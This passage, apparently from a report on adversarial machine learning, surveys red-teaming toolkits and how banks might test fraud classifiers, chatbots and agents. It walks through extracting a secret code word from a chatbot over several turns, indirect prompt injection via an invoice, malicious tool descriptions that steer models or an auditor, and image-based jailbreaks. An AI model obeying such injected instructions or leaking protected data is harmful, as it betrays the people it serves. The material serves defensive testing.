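With a budget of 200 queries, the attack would have stopped after the first round, at 0.162, and the testers would have recorded the attack on this payment as a failure. The result depends just as much on the size of the permitted change. Suppose the testers repeat the test on 100 blocked payments and find that 20 need a change of at most 0.05 and another 35 need between 0.05 and 0.15. The attack success rate is then 20% with a limit of 0.05 and 55% with a limit of 0.15. ART can plot success rate against permitted change as a "security curve",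 which NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0* lists as a feature, although the plotting tool uses a gradient attack.

The testers have to choose both limits themselves, because the toolkit can't determine what a fraudster could manage. Each query to the live system would be an attempted payment, and the bank might cancel the card after a few refusals. The testers also have to decide how to combine a change in the payment's amount, in pounds, with a change in its time, in hours. Foolbox divides each feature by its permitted range, which puts the features on one scale but treats moving a payment across the whole day as equal to moving its amount from the minimum to the maximum. They must also decide which payments to test and whether a changed label counts as a successful attack, since another control might still block the payment.

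### What the toolkits cover, and which are still maintained

ART sorts attacks into evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. The last two correspond to most of the privacy attacks in NIST's taxonomy. The dates in this table come from *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026), which examined 28 projects on 21 January 2026.

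| Toolkit | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction | Inference | Year of last code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Yes | No | No | No | 2023 |
| Foolbox | Yes | No | No | No | 2024 |
| ART | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2025 |
| TextAttack | Yes, for text | No | No | No | 2025 |
| Counterfit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2025 |

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes version 1.4 of ART as the first to cover all four classes. It lists three kinds of inference attack: membership inference, attribute inference and model inversion. It does not list property inference or energy-latency attacks.

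Owotogbe and colleagues call a project active if its main code changed in the previous 180 days. Only five of the 28 projects were active, and ART is the only one of those in the table. TextAttack and Counterfit had changed earlier in 2025. Microsoft has since built a separate toolkit, PyRIT, for generative systems. CleverHans had more GitHub stars than any other project in the study, even though its code had not changed since 2023.

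An inactive toolkit may still work, but frameworks keep changing, so a tester should check that it runs with the bank's current software. Active toolkits also drop old frameworks. ART, for example, removed support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. ART's releases have also slowed. Version 1.20.1 dates from July 2025, according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed it as the newest in June 2026, although the project had averaged a release about every five weeks.

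Attack counts are a poor guide to coverage. Owotogbe and colleagues credit Counterfit with 82 attacks and ART with 74, even though Counterfit borrows many of its attacks from ART. The lists in the project's instructions, Microsoft's *Counterfit*, do add up to 82: 19 for text, 50 for images and 13 for tabular data. But all 13 tabular attacks are also on the image list, and 31 of the image entries are ordinary edits, such as cropping a picture or adding an emoji, so the lists contain 38 distinct attack algorithms.

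Across the 28 projects, evasion makes up 89.1% of the supported attacks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, likewise found only a few libraries that implemented poisoning attacks, with ART offering the most. One likely reason is that evasion is much easier to test. A tester needs only a trained model and some inputs, and can tell immediately from the predicted label whether the attack worked. To test poisoning, the tester has to alter the training data and retrain the model for each attempt. Testing membership inference requires records known to be in the training set and others known not to be, and testing extraction requires a way to compare the copied model with the original.

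The figure probably also reflects how Owotogbe and colleagues searched. They started from 11 known robustness toolboxes and took their search terms from those projects' documentation, so they were more likely to find similar tools than specialised privacy software. The supply of attack code also doesn't show what a bank should test first. Most of these toolkits can't test for poisoning, for example, which a bank may need to do if its classifier retrains on customer reports.

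### From changed features to real payments and programs

An image's features are its pixels, so anyone who can upload a file can make exactly the change that an attack calculates. An attack on a camera is harder, because the altered object must still fool the model from different angles and in different light. ART addresses this problem with a wrapper that averages the model's outputs over many random transformations of the input.

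An attacker can't directly edit the features of a model that classifies payments or programs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the model's numerical inputs, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. Suppose a malware classifier counts the network connections a program makes and the files it opens. An attack in the feature space might reduce the connections from twelve to three and add 2.5 files. But the malware may need all twelve connections to steal data, and a program can only open a whole number of files.

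Changing one feature can also change others. Suppose the fraud ring can raise the second feature of its payment by making small, honest-looking purchases first. That feature has a weight of −1, so raising it by 0.3 would cancel the score of 0.3 if nothing else changed. But if the purchases raise the third feature by the same amount, its weight of 0.5 cancels half the benefit, and the ring has to raise the second feature by 0.6. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* calls such unintended changes side-effect features. An attacker can either calculate a target set of features and look for real edits that come close to it, or make real edits first and check the model's output.

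A test on features alone can therefore exaggerate the danger by counting payments that nobody could make. It can also understate the danger if it limits how much the features can change. Researchers limit changes to images so that people won't notice them, but a fraudulent payment doesn't have to resemble the original. A fraud ring that only wants the money can switch merchants or split one large payment into ten small ones, and a limit of 0.15 might exclude both.

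Telling the toolkit which features an attacker controls partly solves the problem. ART 1.5.0 added this option, called a mask, to one of its gradient attacks. A mask can hold the merchant's country fixed, but it doesn't account for features that change together. The bank's testers could instead write a Python wrapper that accepts only what a customer can choose, such as the amount and time, and uses the bank's own software to calculate the features from those. HopSkipJump would then search only among payments that somebody could make. This works well for amounts and times, but not for the choice of merchant, because there are no intermediate values between two merchants.

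## Toolkits for testing language models and agents

Counterfit let Microsoft's security staff attack classifiers from a command line, but it did not meet their needs when they began to test generative systems. Microsoft announced a new toolkit, PyRIT, in February 2024 and described three ways that testing generative systems differed. A red team has to look for harms such as unfair or inaccurate content as well as security failures. The same input can produce different outputs. Generative systems also vary widely in architecture, from standalone chatbots to features inside existing programs, and may handle text, audio, images or video.

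Because outputs vary, one attempt proves little. If a message makes the bank's chatbot reveal private data 5% of the time, a tester who sends it once has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and one who sends it ten times still has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, gives this as one reason to automate, since testing at scale helps a team estimate how likely a failure is. The fraud classifier doesn't have this problem because the same payment always gets the same score.

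A toolkit for testing language models and agents needs a scorer that can interpret free text. It also needs a source of new messages, because small numerical changes don't work on words.

Toolkits for generative systems come in three main designs. A scanner runs a collection of prepared attacks and reports which ones worked. An orchestrator manages a conversation in which each message can depend on the last reply. A test suite stores selected tests with an application's code and reruns them when the code changes.

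### The scanner: garak

The scanner garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) is a free program that NVIDIA maintains with outside contributors. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, explain that they modelled it on Nmap, which sends packets of data across a network and analyses the responses to find out which computers are there. Their program sends prompts to a language model and analyses the replies. It has five main parts:

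- A generator connects garak to the system under test. It can be any program or web service that returns text for an input, even one without a language model.
- A probe contains attacks aimed at one kind of weakness. For example, one probe checks whether a model repeats its training data, and another checks whether it recommends software packages that don't exist. (A criminal could register the invented name and publish malware under it.)
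- A detector decides whether a reply shows the weakness. Some detectors search for particular words, while others are trained classifiers. The one for invented packages looks up each name in a public index.
- A buff alters the probe's prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them, or changes a setting of the model.
- A harness runs the probes and passes the replies to the right detectors.

By default, the harness runs one probe at a time with the detectors that probe recommends. If a user specifies only a model, garak runs every probe in the collection, which makes it useful for a first look at an unfamiliar system. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a test with a set plan can be brittle and covers little of what users might type. They added an adaptive probe in which a second language model converses with the target and reacts to its answers. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability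 scanner*, the project's package page, still describes this probe as a prototype. The probe uses a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and only tries to elicit toxic text.

At the end of a run, garak can group the results by OWASP's Top 10 or by other schemes. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings produce different headline results from the same model replies, so a tester should choose a scheme that suits the application before looking at the scores.

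### The orchestrator: PyRIT

Microsoft's red team began PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. Munoz and Minnich (2024) present it as a framework that works with any model or platform. Testers assemble an attack from interchangeable parts, much as in TextAttack.

A target is anything that receives a prompt, usually a model, though it can also be a file store. Datasets supply prompts and templates. Converters change a prompt's form, for example by translating it, rephrasing it or placing it over an image, and testers can apply several in a row. Scorers rate the replies, and the memory records the interaction. The attack component combines these parts and selects what to send next.

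Early versions of PyRIT called the attack component an orchestrator, a name that still describes the design well. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, version 0.10.0 rewrote large parts of the software to give attacks a better structure. It also separated the objective (what the tester wants to achieve) from the prompt (the text sent to the target). By May 2026, Microsoft's documentation used "attack" throughout. PyRIT's memory has also moved from a DuckDB database to SQLite or Azure SQL. Old tutorials may therefore refer to parts that no longer exist under those names.

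PyRIT supports single-turn attacks, which send one message and score the reply, and multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, which build on earlier replies. It now also has a scanner. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, a scan combines a target, a configuration and a "scenario", which is a reusable package of attacks, data and scoring. PyRIT can therefore run prepared tests, and garak has an adaptive probe, so the two designs overlap. The parts of garak and PyRIT correspond roughly as follows.

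| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the system under test | Generator | Target |
| Supply the attacks | Probe | Dataset and attack |
| Alter a prompt before sending it | Buff | Converter |
| Judge the reply | Detector | Scorer |
| Run the test | Harness | Attack |
| Keep the record | Report file and hit log | Memory |

### A code word in both tools

Suppose the bank's testers want to know whether its chatbot can keep information confidential. In a test copy, they add a code word, "marigold", to the system prompt and instruct the chatbot never to reveal it. Leaking the word would harm nobody, but the chatbot receives it the same way it would receive real confidential instructions.

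To use garak, the testers set up a generator with the test copy's address. They write a probe with 20 requests for the word, some direct and some indirect, and a detector that searches each reply for "marigold". They leave the buffs off for the first run.

The harness sends each request ten times, which is garak's default, and passes the 200 replies to the detector. If 12 replies contain the word, garak marks the result as a failure and reports a 6% failure rate. It writes the prompts, replies and detector results to a report file and copies the failures into a hit log. It also produces a summary that the testers can open in a web browser.

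A person reviews the results after the run. The hit log might show that one request worked all ten times and another worked twice, or that 12 different requests each worked once. Both patterns give a failure rate of 6%, but an attacker would much prefer a request that works every time. The reviewer should also read some of the replies that passed, since a chatbot that spelled the word backwards would have leaked it without triggering the detector.

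With PyRIT, the testers set the objective of making the chatbot reveal its code word. They need three targets: the chatbot, a model to write the messages and a model to judge the replies. They tell the judge the code word. They then choose a multi-turn attack with a limit of five messages and add a converter that translates each message into Spanish, to test whether the chatbot keeps the secret in that language.

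Suppose the first message asks for the word and the chatbot refuses. The scorer returns "false", and PyRIT passes the refusal and the score to the attacking model. The next message approaches the subject less directly, and the chatbot mentions that the word is the name of a flower. The scorer returns "false" again, but the attacking model now has a clue. The chatbot answers the third message with "caléndula", which is Spanish for marigold. A search for the English word would miss this, but the scorer recognises it and returns "true", which ends the attack.

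PyRIT's memory stores the conversation, the scores and the result. According to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, people can also take part during the attack by editing a message before PyRIT sends it or by deciding the final score. In this example, a tester might decide that naming the type of word was already a leak. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes CoPyRIT, a graphical interface in which a tester can conduct the whole conversation.

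If the testers ran 20 such conversations and nine ended in a leak, PyRIT's success rate would be 45%. They couldn't conclude that PyRIT was seven times as effective as garak, because the 6% is a share of replies to single messages and the 45% is a share of conversations of up to five messages. PyRIT did reveal that the chatbot gives hints, which the fixed list might have missed. But the attacking model may write different messages next time, so a second run after a repair wouldn't be quite the same test. Testers can check the repair more easily by saving the messages that worked and sending them again.

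### Test suites: Promptfoo and RAMPART

Promptfoo is a program for keeping and rerunning such tests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), in which the security company Dreadnode presents its own red-teaming agent, describes Promptfoo's approach as driven by configuration. The tester lists the test cases and models in a file written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. For the code word, the file could contain the chatbot's address, the requests that worked and a rule that no reply may contain "marigold" or "caléndula". The bank can store this file with the chatbot's code and run the tests after every change. It can also replace the address to run the same tests on another developer's model.

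Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 so that engineers could test agents while building them. The company had already used it internally, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that RAMPART builds on PyRIT, which suits security researchers who examine a finished system. RAMPART's tests use pytest, a common Python testing tool, and can run automatically whenever someone proposes a code change. If a test fails, the team can block the change until someone fixes the fault.

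RAMPART's most mature tests cover indirect prompt injection. At the bank, an engineer could turn the dishonest merchant's invoice into a test in four steps:

1. Write a short adapter that connects RAMPART to the agent.
2. Give the agent the invoice, with its hidden instructions, and ask it to dispute the charge.
3. Check which tools the agent called and with what values.
4. Fail the test if the agent opened a dispute over the wrong payment.

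The third step matters because the agent's reply could be polite and still conceal a wrong action, which a scorer that checked only the text would miss.

Ordinary software tests are usually written to give the same result every time, but an agent may resist the invoice's instructions on one run and follow them on the next. RAMPART can therefore repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. If the bank runs its test 20 times and requires 16 safe runs, an agent that is safe 90% of the time would pass about 96% of the time, so the engineers would see a false alarm roughly once every 25 changes. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would still pass about 24% of the time. More repetitions would distinguish the two agents better but would take more time and money.

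The threshold also has to suit the action. If an agent is safe 80% of the time, a merchant who sends ten such invoices has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That might be acceptable if the worst result is an odd summary, but it is far too high for payments.

Microsoft wants teams to turn every finding from a red team or a real incident into a test of this kind, so that an old weakness can't return unnoticed. Engineers may, however, block only the specific attack in the test without fixing the underlying weakness. A filter that blocks the exact words on the merchant's invoice would pass the test but fail against a reworded invoice. Microsoft therefore wants teams to check repairs against variants of the original attack, and RAMPART can generate hostile text for this purpose. RAMPART can't identify a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, and Microsoft recommends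 using it alongside a dedicated red team.

### Testing an agent and the software around it

PyRIT can also test indirect prompt injection by using two targets in turn. It writes a document with planted instructions to a file store, then asks the assistant to read it. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* points out that PyRIT doesn't run agents or call tools itself, and can't confirm whether the surrounding system enforces its rules. In the invoice case, PyRIT could deliver the hidden instructions and score the chatbot's reply, but the bank would have to add its own code to find out whether a dispute had been opened.

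AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, covers more of the system. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four layers and argues that each needs its own testing method.

The infrastructure layer is the software that runs the model. AI-Infra-Guard identifies each program and its version, then compares them with more than 1,400 rules about known vulnerabilities in over 75 AI components. This resembles ordinary security scanning, but AI projects often number their releases in ways that ordinary scanners misinterpret. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running models, uses build numbers such as b7824.

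The main concern at the protocol and tool layer is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. An MCP server gives the model a description of each tool in plain language. Because the model treats this description as trusted, a malicious description can steer the model's behaviour. Fixed rules can't recognise every misleading description, so AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to examine the server's code and descriptions. It applies the same method to "skills", packages that add abilities to an agent.

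AI-Infra-Guard tests the agent's behaviour by conversing with the running system. The test escalates in stages, and stop rules limit its cost. The tool also uses canary tokens, which are marker strings that reveal a leak if they appear where they shouldn't. The word "marigold" was the canary token in the code-word test, though a long random string would be better because the agent is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

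AI-Infra-Guard tests the model layer by transforming prompts from sixteen datasets in more than 26 ways and using a judge model to determine which attempts succeeded. This test produces a success rate, whereas the infrastructure scan produces a list of known faults.

Yang and colleagues make a good case for separating the methods. No fixed pattern can determine whether a model has complied with a harmful request, and a language model would be slow and unreliable at comparing version numbers. People should also interpret each module's results separately. Every module produces a security score and a list of issues, but the scores rest on different kinds of evidence, so the bank shouldn't assume that a good score for the model makes up for a poor one for the server.

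Attackers can also target a language model used as an auditor. A malicious tool description could contain instructions for the auditor, such as an order to report that the tool is safe. Yang and colleagues designed the auditor to treat everything it examines as untrusted, which they say mitigates the problem. Defences against indirect prompt injection are imperfect, so the bank should still have a person check the tools that can move money.

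### Attacks that use images

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that contains 37 attacks on multimodal models, which accept images or other media as well as text. The toolkit has separate parts for models, datasets, attacks, judges and evaluation, and an orchestrator coordinates them. It can run many attacks at once because it sends new requests without waiting for earlier replies.

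Images give an attacker back the small numerical steps that text lacks. Suppose an attacker with white-box access wants the model to produce a particular forbidden reply, r, and can alter both an image v and a text t. Wang and colleagues describe the attack as a search for the altered versions v' and t' that minimise

−log p(r | v', t'; θ).

This quantity is small when the model is likely to produce r. The attacker can follow gradients through the image much as they would against an image classifier. No pixel may change by more than ε, the same kind of limit as in the fast gradient sign method. The altered text must also stay below a limit on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. Without that limit, the search might produce gibberish that a simple filter could detect.

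Most of OpenRT's attacks are black-box. Some rewrite a request once, while others use a multi-turn conversation or coordinate several attacking models. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models with the toolkit and report an average attack success rate of 49.14%. Rates ranged from 13.44% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Their abstract describes 49.14% as a maximum for leading models, but their introduction gives it as the average.

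Averages hide large differences between attacks. One multi-turn method succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5% of cases, and another succeeded in 90.5%. A tester who had tried only the first would have thought the model almost immune. Developers have since released newer models, so these results are more useful as evidence for testing with several methods than as a guide to which model is safest today.

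Wang and colleagues also compare OpenRT with nine other frameworks, though not with garak or Promptfoo. They count nine attack methods in PyRIT, but they include only methods from peer-reviewed papers and treat variants as one method. They also list PyRIT as limited to text, although Microsoft's documentation for it already included audio and image converters in April 2025. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what each toolkit can do, though it gives a rough idea of the published attacks each one covers.

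### Current tools and who owns them

The last column of this table gives version numbers for garak and PyRIT from their package pages. For the other tools, it gives the date of a recent release, report or announcement.

| Tool | Maintainer | Design | What it tests | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA and outside contributors | Scanner | Language models and chat systems | 0.15.0 (listed in June 2026) |
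| PyRIT | Microsoft and outside contributors | Orchestrator with a scanner | Generative models and applications, including multimodal ones | 1.2.1 |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, which OpenAI has agreed to buy | Test suite | Language-model applications | Purchase announced in March 2026 |
| RAMPART | Microsoft | Test suite | Agents | Released in May 2026 |
| OpenRT | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Orchestrator | Text and image models | Paper of January 2026 |
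| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Scanner with multi-turn tests | Servers, tools, agents and models | Report of June 2026 |

Testers can combine these tools. *BlackIce* (2025) describes a ready-made software environment for AI red teaming that saves them some of the installation work.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to create and run agents (see also SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools, and it promised to continue the open-source project.

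The purchase would give OpenAI a conflict of interest. A bank might use Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, and OpenAI would profit if its own model did better. OpenAI could influence the result without falsifying anything, because the owner of a test suite can choose which attacks run by default, which model judges the replies and how soon to add a newly published attack. These choices can favour one developer even if nobody intends them to.

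The best reply is that the code is open, so anyone can inspect the tests, and others could copy the code and continue without OpenAI if it neglected or biased the project. A model developer also has reason to want good tests, because a customer whose agent leaks data may stop paying for it. Companies that would never have installed a separate tool may run tests that come with the platform they already use.

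Open code protects users from some kinds of bias better than others, because an outsider can read the attacks in the collection but has to know the field well to notice which ones are missing. The promise to continue the open-source project doesn't mean that everything OpenAI builds into Frontier will be open.

The concern about Promptfoo applies to most of the tools in the table, because Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tencent also develop language models. These companies have the staff and practical experience to build good toolkits, and a rule against using their software would leave testers with much less to choose from.

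The bank can limit the problem without a neutral supplier by writing some of its own tests, using a judge model from a different developer than the chatbot's, and repeating important comparisons with a second toolkit. It should also keep the chatbot's full replies so that an auditor who distrusts the original judge can score them again.

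## Which barriers to testing the tools lower

To test its fraud classifier or chatbot, a bank needs someone who knows which attacks exist and can either program them or use software that carries them out. The software has to run on the bank's computers, and the bank has to pay for computing time and queries. The testers also need access to the system and permission to attack it. Someone then has to interpret the results. A tool may remove one of these barriers and leave the rest.

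| Barrier | What lowers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of attacks | Taxonomies; scanners with prepared attacks, such as garak; Dreadnode's agent, which chooses the attacks | Knowing what would do harm in this particular system |
| Programming | The command lines of Counterfit and garak; Promptfoo's settings files; Dreadnode's agent | Connecting unusual systems and writing new attacks |
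| Installation | BlackIce | Keeping the software up to date |
| Computing and query cost | Attacks that need fewer queries, such as HopSkipJump | The bill for a large test |
| Access and legal permission | Black-box attacks | The permission itself |
| Interpretation | Scorers, severity grades and automatic reports | Checking the scorer and judging the harm |

### What organisations lacked in 2020

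When Microsoft launched the forerunner of ATLAS, it cited a survey of 28 organisations by its own staff, published as *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). The staff interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, who were sometimes the same person.

Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their systems, the figure Microsoft publicised. In the findings, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The shares are almost the same (89% and 88%), but only 22 of 25 matches the paper's breakdown of answers.

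Software for testing models already existed, and Kumar and colleagues mention two examples, CleverHans and ART. But many security analysts assumed that frameworks such as TensorFlow were already secure against adversarial attacks because large companies had released them. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust. People who believe someone else has dealt with a problem have little reason to look for a toolkit. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the work.

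The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. Most toolkits concentrate on evasion, so they mainly simplify tests for an attack that few of these organisations put first. Kumar and colleagues suspect that publicity around Tay drew attention to poisoning, so the answers may be a poor guide to the real risk.

The sample contained no startups, came mainly from the United States and Europe, and leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so its percentages are not reliable estimates for industry as a whole. These organisations were probably better prepared than most.

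### What newer surveys add

According to the World Economic Forum, the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in its 2025 survey to 64% in 2026, and 40% said they review them periodically before deployment. These figures cover any kind of security assessment, so the 64% may include organisations that have never attacked a model.

Expertise still seems scarce. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), 50% of respondents named a lack of internal expertise as a top barrier to securing AI systems, and 75% relied on existing security controls. According to The Hacker News (2026), the survey covered 300 chief information security officers and other senior security leaders in the United States. Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits from reports of a shortage. Neither survey repeats the 2020 question, so we can't tell how far working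 knowledge has spread.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. They found no such link for a background in machine learning. The result fits the 2020 interviews, but a sample this small, partly recruited at a cybersecurity conference, can't establish a pattern.

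Lack of knowledge may not be the whole explanation either. An earlier study of 72 participants, summarised by Kakkad and colleagues, found that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness because their employers put functionality first. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), by Mink and colleagues, notes that people usually blame missing defences on a lack of knowledge, and uses interviews to look for the underlying causes. Free toolkits also don't give developers more time, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that red teaming in industry competes for time and attention within product release cycles.

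### Who counts as a non-expert

In 2021, Microsoft presented Counterfit as a way to hide the internal workings of models so that security professionals could focus on assessing the models. Five years later, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* called it too complex for "non-expert practitioners who need routine security validation". Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda and Will Pearce, two of the paper's three authors, had helped write Counterfit.

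Counterfit removed much of the programming needed to test a model, but less of the need to understand attacks. An analyst at a bank could use it to run HopSkipJump on a fraud classifier without programming the algorithm, but would still have to connect the classifier, know which attack suits it and set the limits.

The intended users have changed too. *PersonaTeaming* describes red teams that now include policy analysts, product managers and experts in other subjects, who may not know the vocabulary of adversarial prompting. A tool that a penetration tester found simple in 2021 could be useless to them. Dheekonda and his co-authors also have a newer product to promote, which gives them a reason to stress the difficulty of the old one.

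Prepared attacks help non-specialists most at the start. A product manager can run all of garak's probes without being able to name one. But no general collection includes a particular bank's rule about when a customer may dispute a payment, and a tester who doesn't know that rule won't notice when the bank's chatbot breaks it.

### Fourteen tools in one container

Testers may struggle to install several toolkits together because the toolkits can require different versions of the same programming library. A single Python environment can hold only one version, so installing a second toolkit can break the first. The tester can build a separate environment for each, but then has to switch between them and can't easily combine the toolkits' parts. Some cloud services make this harder because their notebooks (web pages in which people write and run code) provide only one Python environment at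 a time.

*BlackIce*, by three members of the AI red team at the software company Databricks, packages 14 open-source tools in a ready-made container, a file that holds programs together with everything they need to run. It is modeled on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many penetration-testing tools already installed. BlackIce's tools include garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, ART and CleverHans.

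BlackIce packages its 14 tools according to how people use them. Eight are "static", which means that a tester can run them with simple commands and very little programming. BlackIce gives each of these its own isolated environment and a short command that opens it. The other six are "dynamic" and let testers write their own attacks in Python. Dynamic tools normally share one environment so that a tester's code can combine them, but BlackIce isolates ART, CleverHans and EasyEdit because their old requirements conflict badly with those of newer tools such as PyRIT.

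The container also fixes the version of every tool, so teams that use the same copy run the same software and can reproduce each other's tests more easily. However, it leaves out any attacks that a toolkit's maintainers have added since the fixed version. Users can change the version numbers and rebuild the container, but this takes some of the technical skill that BlackIce otherwise makes unnecessary.

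The BlackIce paper claims that the toolkit "greatly reduces the effort" of a comprehensive assessment, but it reports no measurements of time or errors. The claim is plausible for installation, but it is more doubtful that the assessment would be comprehensive. The paper maps BlackIce's capabilities to ATLAS under six headings, including prompt injection, data leakage, evasion and malicious model files. None covers training-data poisoning or membership inference, even though ART can test for both. The six headings would not prompt a bank to test for poisoning in a classifier that it retrains on customers' fraud reports.

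### What automation adds, and what it costs

Once the software works, a tester can send far more attacks than anyone could type. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this helps, using records from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. Dreadnode runs the site and employed the whole research team. In a typical challenge, a language model guards a secret string of characters and the user tries to extract it. Users can type into a web page or send requests from a program, for which the site supplies example code.

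The data cover 400 days ending in March 2025 and contain 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand.

In these percentages, all of one user's attempts at one challenge count as a single case. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. According to the paper's abstract, 5.2% of users employed automation, but that figure matches the share of cases that were automated (347 of about 6,630).

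The difference in volume was enormous. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. They counted 868 automated sessions, however, and at that average these would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the data. The averages do fit if they refer to efforts:

347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 ≈ 214,000.

On this reading, the automated efforts account for about three-quarters of all attempts. They used roughly 680 attempts for every challenge solved, while the manual efforts used about 17. Part of the gap must exist because people automated the hard challenges more often. Even so, automation mostly helped by making it practical to keep trying after many failures. In one example, a program failed 613 times before a small variation made a chatbot reveal a hidden database table. In a manual example, a person needed 12 attempts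 to extract a secret by presenting the request as a game.

The 22-point difference in success probably overstates how much a script would help a given tester, because people chose for themselves whether to automate, and those who did were probably more skilled or more determined. The way sessions were classified widens the gap further. The logs don't record who used a program, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the number and timing of requests, with help from a trained classifier and two language models. Their first rule labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who lost interest after three requests would count as a manual failure.

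The choice of challenge also affects the comparison. Mulla and colleagues point out that nobody writes a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation appears more often on difficult challenges. Comparing the automated and manual groups on the same challenge largely removes this problem, and the automated group still did better on 25 of the 30 challenges. However, some of these comparisons involve very few people, and none accounts for differences between the users in the two groups.

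The study counts mixed efforts, in which someone worked both by hand and with a program, as automated. This lowers the success rate for automation, because purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed ones 63.1%. Many people in the mixed group may have turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would give that group more than its share of hard cases.

The evidence on speed is weaker. The median solving time was 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand, which makes manual work 7.7 times as fast, but the paper reports 5.2 times. It also gives a manual solving time for one challenge that nobody solved by hand, according to its table. The comparison includes easy puzzles that people solved in seconds, which favours manual work.

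A better study would randomly assign testers to work with or without a program, on the same challenges and for the same time. Until someone runs one, the Crucible data support the modest conclusion that some weaknesses appear only after hundreds of attempts, which few people will make by hand. The data also suggest that making programming easier is not enough by itself, since users had example code and still worked by hand about 95% of the time.

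Automation replaces the bank's labour cost with a bill for queries. If its chatbot runs on a rented model, the bank pays the developer for each attempt, and it may also pay for the models that write the attacks and judge the replies.

### An agent that writes the tests

Dreadnode's own agent removes the most programming from testing. The tester types a goal in ordinary language, such as finding out whether a model will write malicious software. The agent then writes a Python script, runs it, collects the results and files a report. The tester can then ask it to try another attack or concentrate on partial failures, and the agent remembers what it has already done. When the tester doesn't know which attack to use, the agent can recommend one.

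*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* lists more than 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scorers. Four of the attacks, including HopSkipJump, work on predictive systems, so a bank could in principle test its fraud classifier and its chatbot through the same interface. An agent writes the scripts, and the tester can inspect and rerun every one.

Dheekonda, Pearce and their co-author Nick Landers tested the agent on Llama Scout, a Meta language model, with 68 goals involving harmful content or unfair bias. The agent used three attack methods that refine their prompts in response to the model's replies. It ran these methods alone and combined with four transformations, such as translation and role-play. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

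The agent completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours without anyone writing code. If each trial involved one call to the attacking model, one to the target and one to the judge, the test used about 23,000 calls. One method needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, while the other two needed 9.4 and 8.6.

The case study shows that someone who writes no code can launch a large test in an afternoon, but it doesn't establish the speedup in the paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*. The three hours were measured, while "weeks" is the authors' description of how people work with other toolkits. No group of experts tested Llama Scout with PyRIT or garak for comparison, and the authors acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They also say that a full assessment would take days, because this one used only a few attacks and kinds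 of harm.

### Recounting the 85%

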